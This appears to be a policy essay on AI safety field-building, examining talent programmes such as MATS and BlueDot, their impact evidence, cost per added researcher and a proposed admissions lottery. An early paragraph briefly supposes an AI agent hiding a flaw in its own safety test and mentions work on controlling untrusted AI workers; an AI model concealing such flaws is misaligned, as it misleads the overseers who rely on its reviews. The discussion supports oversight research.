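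Agents could also worsen the shortage of senior people by taking over the work from which juniors learn. In security, junior analysts traditionally start by sorting alerts and passing on the serious ones, and agents can now do much of this. SANS Institute found that, among organisations whose roles had changed, 32% had reduced the number of security analysts. Only 16% of organisations reported a fall in total headcount. A company that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately, but may have nobody qualified to check its agents ten years later. Every employer in the field shares the resulting shortage, so each has a reason to leave the training to others.

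Checking work matters more in AI safety than in most research, because the agent doing the work may be the kind of system under study. A model that hides a flaw in its own safety test could mislead a team that relies on the same model to review the test. Other models can do some of the review, but people have to decide which ones to trust and limit what an agent can do if that trust is misplaced. This is partly a security problem, and very few people work on it. Chaver estimated that between 5 and 15 people had contributed to methods for safely using AI workers that a company does not trust, and between 1 and 5 to detecting and stopping AI systems that run without permission.

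## What deliberate field-building can change

Funders have put at least $70 million into programmes that find and train people for AI safety, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 such programmes. The audit cites an estimate that research programmes will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Dedicated safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, so they would have to triple in size to hire all those fellows.

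Training is only one tool for field-building, the deliberate effort to enlarge or shape a research field. Each of the main tools addresses a different shortage, and using the wrong one can waste a lot of money.

| Tool | Shortage it addresses | How it should work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | Too few people, or people with only one of two skills | Teach many people the basics cheaply and show them where they could work | Attract people who were already on their way into the field |
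| Mentored fellowships | Too few people with research experience | Pair a newcomer with a researcher for a few months, ideally producing a paper and a reference | Use up mentors' time on people who then find no post |
| Grants to established researchers | Too few supervisors, or too few people with both skills | Pay someone with a laboratory and students to take up a new problem | Pay for work that would have happened anyway, under a new name |
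| New venues | Specialists who rarely meet | Give work between two disciplines a place where it counts towards a career | Become a meeting place for people who already know one another |
| Permanent posts | Too few funded posts, and later too few supervisors | Keep people long enough to train successors | Tie up money for decades in a topic that may stop mattering |

Many people who start a course don't finish it. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs some of the largest courses. In its mid-2024 alignment course, 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). The success rate among graduates can therefore look much better than the rate among everyone who started.

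Fellowships take more resources because they need mentors. Support staff can help mentors get a little more done. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the median mentor reported getting 10% more done because the programme supplied research managers. Fellowships also tend to produce people similar to those who run them. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that most programmes select and train researchers, which leaves few candidates for advocacy or for running organisations.

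The other three tools (grants to established researchers, conferences and permanent posts) have been evaluated less. The main risk with the grants is that they go to people already close to the subject, as NSF's first safe-learning awards largely did. The SaTML conference began only after security and machine-learning researchers had started working together. Permanent posts seem the best remedy when capable graduates can't find jobs in the field, a problem that more courses would make worse.

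### What the programmes report

None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, although all of them turn away most applicants and so already have a list of people they could use for comparison. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

The most informative evaluation of a course is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, which is fairly old. Staff looked up all 342 people they had accepted and also sent them a survey. The fullest account of MATS is *MATS alumni impact analysis* (2024). Newer figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of analyses of the programme's own data, and from recruitment posts such as *Apply to MATS 9.0* and *Applying to MATS*.

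| Programme | People | Follow-up | Share working in the field | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 342 accepted | Online search for everyone, plus a survey | 36% in 2024, from 5% at the start | None |
| BlueDot, current claim | Over 10,000 alumni | No method published | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | None |
| MATS, first four cohorts | 72 respondents | 46% | 78% in 2024 | None |
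| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 respondents | Opt-in, no rate given | 95% of the 106 in the cohort table | None |
| MATS, recruitment posts | Over 500 researchers supported by 2026 | No rate given | About 80% | None |
| LASR Labs | 12 to 16 per cohort | No report published | 90% | None |
| Talos Fellowship | 83 alumni | No report published | 70% | None |

Of about 157 alumni, 72 (46%) answered the 2024 MATS survey. The missing answers alone mean that the true share of alumni working in the field could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others did, to 90%, if all of them did. The 80% in the recruitment posts is plausible, since anyone can look up where most alumni work, but the posts don't explain how MATS arrived at it.

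The 95% figure is harder to believe. It comes from adding up the cohorts in MATS's table for the 2025 survey, but the accompanying text puts the share at safety organisations at "50–80%+". The same table implies that 81% worked at frontier laboratories, so at least three quarters of respondents must have been counted in both categories. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the results are an upper bound.

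Even a perfect survey could not separate the programme's effect from the effect of selection. MATS made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants in summer 2026, and people who can get through that process have good prospects without the programme. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters takes this as a sign that the programme may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as its effect.

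MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, reasonably replies that many rejected applicants are proficient researchers or engineers who cannot find anything better to do, so talent alone does not get people into the field. MATS could check this by following up with rejected applicants, since it has their names. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's impact in detail without publishing the results. If those studies followed rejected applicants, publishing them would provide more useful evidence than another alumni survey.

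Alumni can say what helped them, but they can't easily know what they would have done otherwise. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Because this figure combines the two answers, it doesn't distinguish fellows who were nearly sure from any who were only being polite.

### The cost of one additional researcher

Suppose an invented programme spends $40,000 on each of 50 fellows, or $2 million in total, and 30 of them go on to work in AI safety. If 20 of the 30 would have done so anyway, the programme has added ten researchers, at $200,000 each. With C for the cost per fellow, p for the share who enter the field and q for the share who would have entered without the programme,

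cost per additional researcher = C / (p − q) = $40,000 / (0.6 − 0.4) = $200,000.

The programme would advertise a placement rate of 60% in every row of the next table. The last two columns assume that each additional researcher stays for five years. The final column also adds one year for each fellow who would have entered the field anyway but now enters a year sooner.

| Would have entered anyway | Additional researchers | Cost per additional researcher | Cost per extra year of work | The same, counting a year gained |
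|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | $67,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| 10 | 20 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| 20 | 10 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $29,000 |
| 25 | 5 | $400,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| 29 | 1 | $2 million | $400,000 | $59,000 |

A small error in the counterfactual changes the results at the bottom of the table far more than those at the top. The results are much less sensitive to such errors if a programme also speeds up people's entry into the field. This helps MATS's case, since Kidd describes its main goal as getting talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. A programme can also measure the time gained by comparing how long fellows and rejected applicants take to find a first job.

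BlueDot's 2022 course is a real example of the same sensitivity. It cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in total. The number of participants working on AI safety rose from 18 to 123, so the course cost about £1,400 for each of the 105 people added. BlueDot Impact credits the course itself with only 20 of them, who had shown no interest in such a career when they applied. Counting only those 20 raises the cost to about £7,500 per person.

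The cost per person is low by either figure, but the 20 depends on a judgement about motives. Some of those 20 might have discovered the field elsewhere, and BlueDot partly concedes this when it writes in one place that "most" of them would not be working in it otherwise. Equally, some of the other 85 might have planned a career in AI safety but never managed to start one without the course. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants it didn't accept in the same way. They were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would have made the course look more effective than it was, but it would still have shown how many entered the field without it.

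The formula also leaves out whether the employer would otherwise have hired an equally good candidate. If so, the field has gained nobody. If that is true of half the ten additional researchers in the example, the cost per additional researcher doubles to $400,000, and a survey of fellows could not detect this. Coefficient Giving has estimated that careers grants across several causes have an average social return of about 5,500 times the money granted, though it calls this estimate early and uncertain. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about who would have done the work otherwise.

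### What founders did in other fields

With so little evidence from AI safety itself, funders have looked at the history of other fields. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, covers cases including bioethics, American geriatrics, environmentalism, the conservative legal movement, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology.

Muehlhauser's main conclusion is that founders have tried most of the obvious methods many times, and that these methods often work. For academic fields, they include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. The fields differed greatly in who paid, how closely donors directed the work, and how much of the growth came from events no founder controlled.

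The two technical fields that struggled are more instructive. Advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work. Both fields attracted a lot of press coverage, which irritated the cryobiologists and chemists whose support they most needed. This fits Frickel and Gross's prediction that new movements meet resistance, and suggests that founders can provoke more resistance than necessary.

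Case studies like these can suggest what to try, but not how often it succeeds. Suppose 100 groups set out to found a field, and 80 of them begin with a workshop. Ten fields survive, eight of which began with a workshop. A historian who studies only the survivors will find that most began with a workshop, and may recommend holding one. But the survival rate was 10% both for groups that held a workshop (8 of 80) and for those that didn't (2 of 20). Adding a few famous failures to the study doesn't solve this, because most failed attempts leave no record.

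*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds such work, relies partly on surveys and conversations in which people now working on AI risk describe what earlier programmes did for them. These accounts are useful for learning which programmes people remember, but finding out what the programmes achieved would also require asking people who took the same courses and then did something else.

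### Whether a close community narrows the field

Growth can have drawbacks that a headcount doesn't show. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that several overlapping groups have merged into one community that produces and judges its own knowledge. The groups share ideas from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, and from the study of threats to human survival. Ahmed and colleagues examined career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other.

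Such a community can narrow what counts as a problem, even if no one intends it. If the same circle advises students, chooses fellows, awards prizes and cites the results, someone who thinks the important risks lie elsewhere may never get far enough to argue for that view.

Some of the MATS data is consistent with the worry, but it doesn't show that MATS turns away people with unusual views. Mentors rate fellows on four things, including "mission alignment". Most of the variation in these ratings reflects a single impression of overall quality, so mission alignment may have little separate effect. Among types of reference, one from an AI safety organisation best predicted which applicants mentors would rank, but a colleague in the field may be the best judge of an applicant's work. A better test would be to give mentors matched applications that differ only in which risks the applicant cares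 about.

A close community may also check its own work less carefully. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. The sample is tiny, and one person coded it. The study also cannot show that closeness is the cause, because it has no matching sample from ordinary machine learning, and few machine-learning papers of any kind are formally replicated.

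There are good reasons for people in a young field to share aims. People who agree on a problem can start without first winning over a discipline, and they will work on it before it offers a secure career. The 30% of MATS alumni who would have come unpaid make it harder to show what the programme adds, but a field with no jobs needs people like them. Cooperative AI also began with a small group who largely agreed. A founder who insisted on representing every view of AI risk from the start might have created a discussion group instead of a research field.

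This defence weakens with time. Once most new papers come from outside dedicated safety organisations, as now seems true at the main conferences, the field no longer needs a shared outlook to survive. Funders could then put some outsiders on selection panels and pay for replications without requiring the founding community to give up its aims.

### Newcomers and experienced converts

Most of the programmes in the audit train people early in their careers. The alternative is to bring in people who already have a relevant profession, such as security engineers. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* found only one entry route designed for mid-career people, and it had run only once.

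Which is better value depends on whether money or mentors' time is scarcer. The next example uses the newcomer from the earlier fellowship, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Newcomer | Experienced convert |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Mentor time per person | 100 hours | 40 hours |
| Rise in the chance of working in the field (p − q) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Money per additional researcher | $200,000 | $400,000 |
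| Mentor time per additional researcher | 500 hours | 80 hours |

An additional newcomer costs $200,000 less than an additional convert but uses 420 more hours of mentoring. Converting people is therefore the better choice if an hour of a mentor's time is worth more than about $476 ($200,000 / 420). That is a high hourly wage, but an hour may be worth that much when it comes from one of the few people whose time limits how fast the whole field can grow.

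Recruiting a convert from another field has a larger effect because converts are less likely to have joined anyway (a lower q). A student who applies to a safety fellowship is often heading into the field already, whereas a security engineer with a good job usually isn't. Converts may also be able to supervise others within a year. But they may keep working on the problems they know and call them AI safety, or go back to better-paid work when the grant ends. Newcomers seem a better choice where the subject is so new that experience elsewhere counts for little, or where their careers will be long enough to justify the training.

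MATS's data gives another reason to look for different applicants. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though the selection process had changed. MATS concludes that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection process does.

A funder can also help the people already in the field. Suppose a research manager costs $150,000 a year and makes 20 researchers 10% more productive. That adds the work of two researchers, at $75,000 a year each. Recruiting an additional researcher in the example costs $200,000, or $40,000 a year over five years, and a salary of, say, $120,000 brings the total to $160,000 a year. Support is cheaper as long as it raises productivity by more than about 4.7%. The 10% matches what the median MATS mentor reported, but a mentor's own estimate is weak evidence. A second manager for the same 20 people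 will also add less than the first, and better management won't make up for a team's lack of expertise in a kind of attack.

### A lottery among near-equal applicants

Programmes could learn a good deal without changing anything. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, as NSF could do with its grant applicants, and checking after 18 months who works full time on AI safety. Most of this information is on public profiles, so no survey is needed, although programmes would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications. The formal version, regression discontinuity, tests for a jump in outcomes at the cutoff score.

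MATS shows why a formal comparison of applicants just above and just below a cutoff can be awkward. Its clearest cutoff in 2026 was the score needed to reach the final stage, which about 600 applicants did. But mentors almost never picked finalists with scores near the bottom, so people just above the cutoff had barely more chance of a place than people just below it. Mentors chose among the finalists, and the score predicted their choices only moderately well. According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, a finalist ranked by at least one mentor had a higher score than a finalist ranked by none about 68% of the time. Comparing the 120 people who received offers with the 63 on the waiting list would be more useful, though mentors preferred the first group for reasons that may also affect those people's careers.

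A lottery removes that problem. Each mentor would first choose any applicants they firmly wanted. For each remaining place, they would name two people they would happily take, and a coin toss would decide between them. With 120 places and 63 people waiting, MATS could probably fill 60 places by choice and draw lots for the other 60 among about 120 applicants.

There is a fairly strong case for treating these applicants as near-equals. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict how mentors would later rate fellows in three cohorts. All the application data together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, and some of that is certainly chance, since each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows. The analysis describes fine ranking within the top fifth as "largely guesswork". It covers only people who were admitted, so it provides little evidence about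 whether the process can tell strong applicants from weak ones, but the lottery requires only that the top applicants be hard to rank against each other.

A trial needs about 95 people in each group, or two cohorts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share working in AI safety. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 in each group, or seven cohorts. Smaller programmes would have to pool their results and agree in advance on what counts as working in the field.

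Kidd objects that mentors are volunteers who want the best fellows, and that every cohort counts if very powerful AI is only a few years away. The first objection mostly disappears if mentors choose both names. The second applies to any research that takes 18 months, but a programme that expects to spend tens of millions of dollars in that time has a lot to gain from knowing whether it works.

Another objection is that a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a programme's value, and they would never enter the lottery. This is true, so the trial would measure the effect only on people near the borderline. A funder could use the result to decide whether to pay for more places, but not whether the programme should exist. Thomas-Walters replies that the exceptional fellows are also the people most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for finding a job, but less so for founding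 an organisation like Apollo Research, a safety organisation whose founder says it would not exist without MATS.

A lottery can also exaggerate what the field gains. Suppose the 60 winners and 60 losers compete for 60 jobs. Without the programme, each group would get 30. With it, the winners get 40 and the losers 20, so the trial shows a gap of 33 percentage points although the same number of people have jobs. The trial would instead understate the gain if losers joined another fellowship and did just as well there. To correct for the exaggeration, the trial could ask employers, when they hire someone, who else they considered and what they would have done without that candidate. Employers do answer such questions; 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports a survey of 91 organisations about the value of its job board.

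A funder could use the same design to compare newcomers with converts by running one lottery among students and another among experienced security researchers. It would record the money and mentor hours each lottery used and add the measured values of p − q to the table above. For people already in the field, the funder could give research managers to a random half of the teams that ask for one. After a year, outside readers would judge each team's work without knowing which teams had received help.
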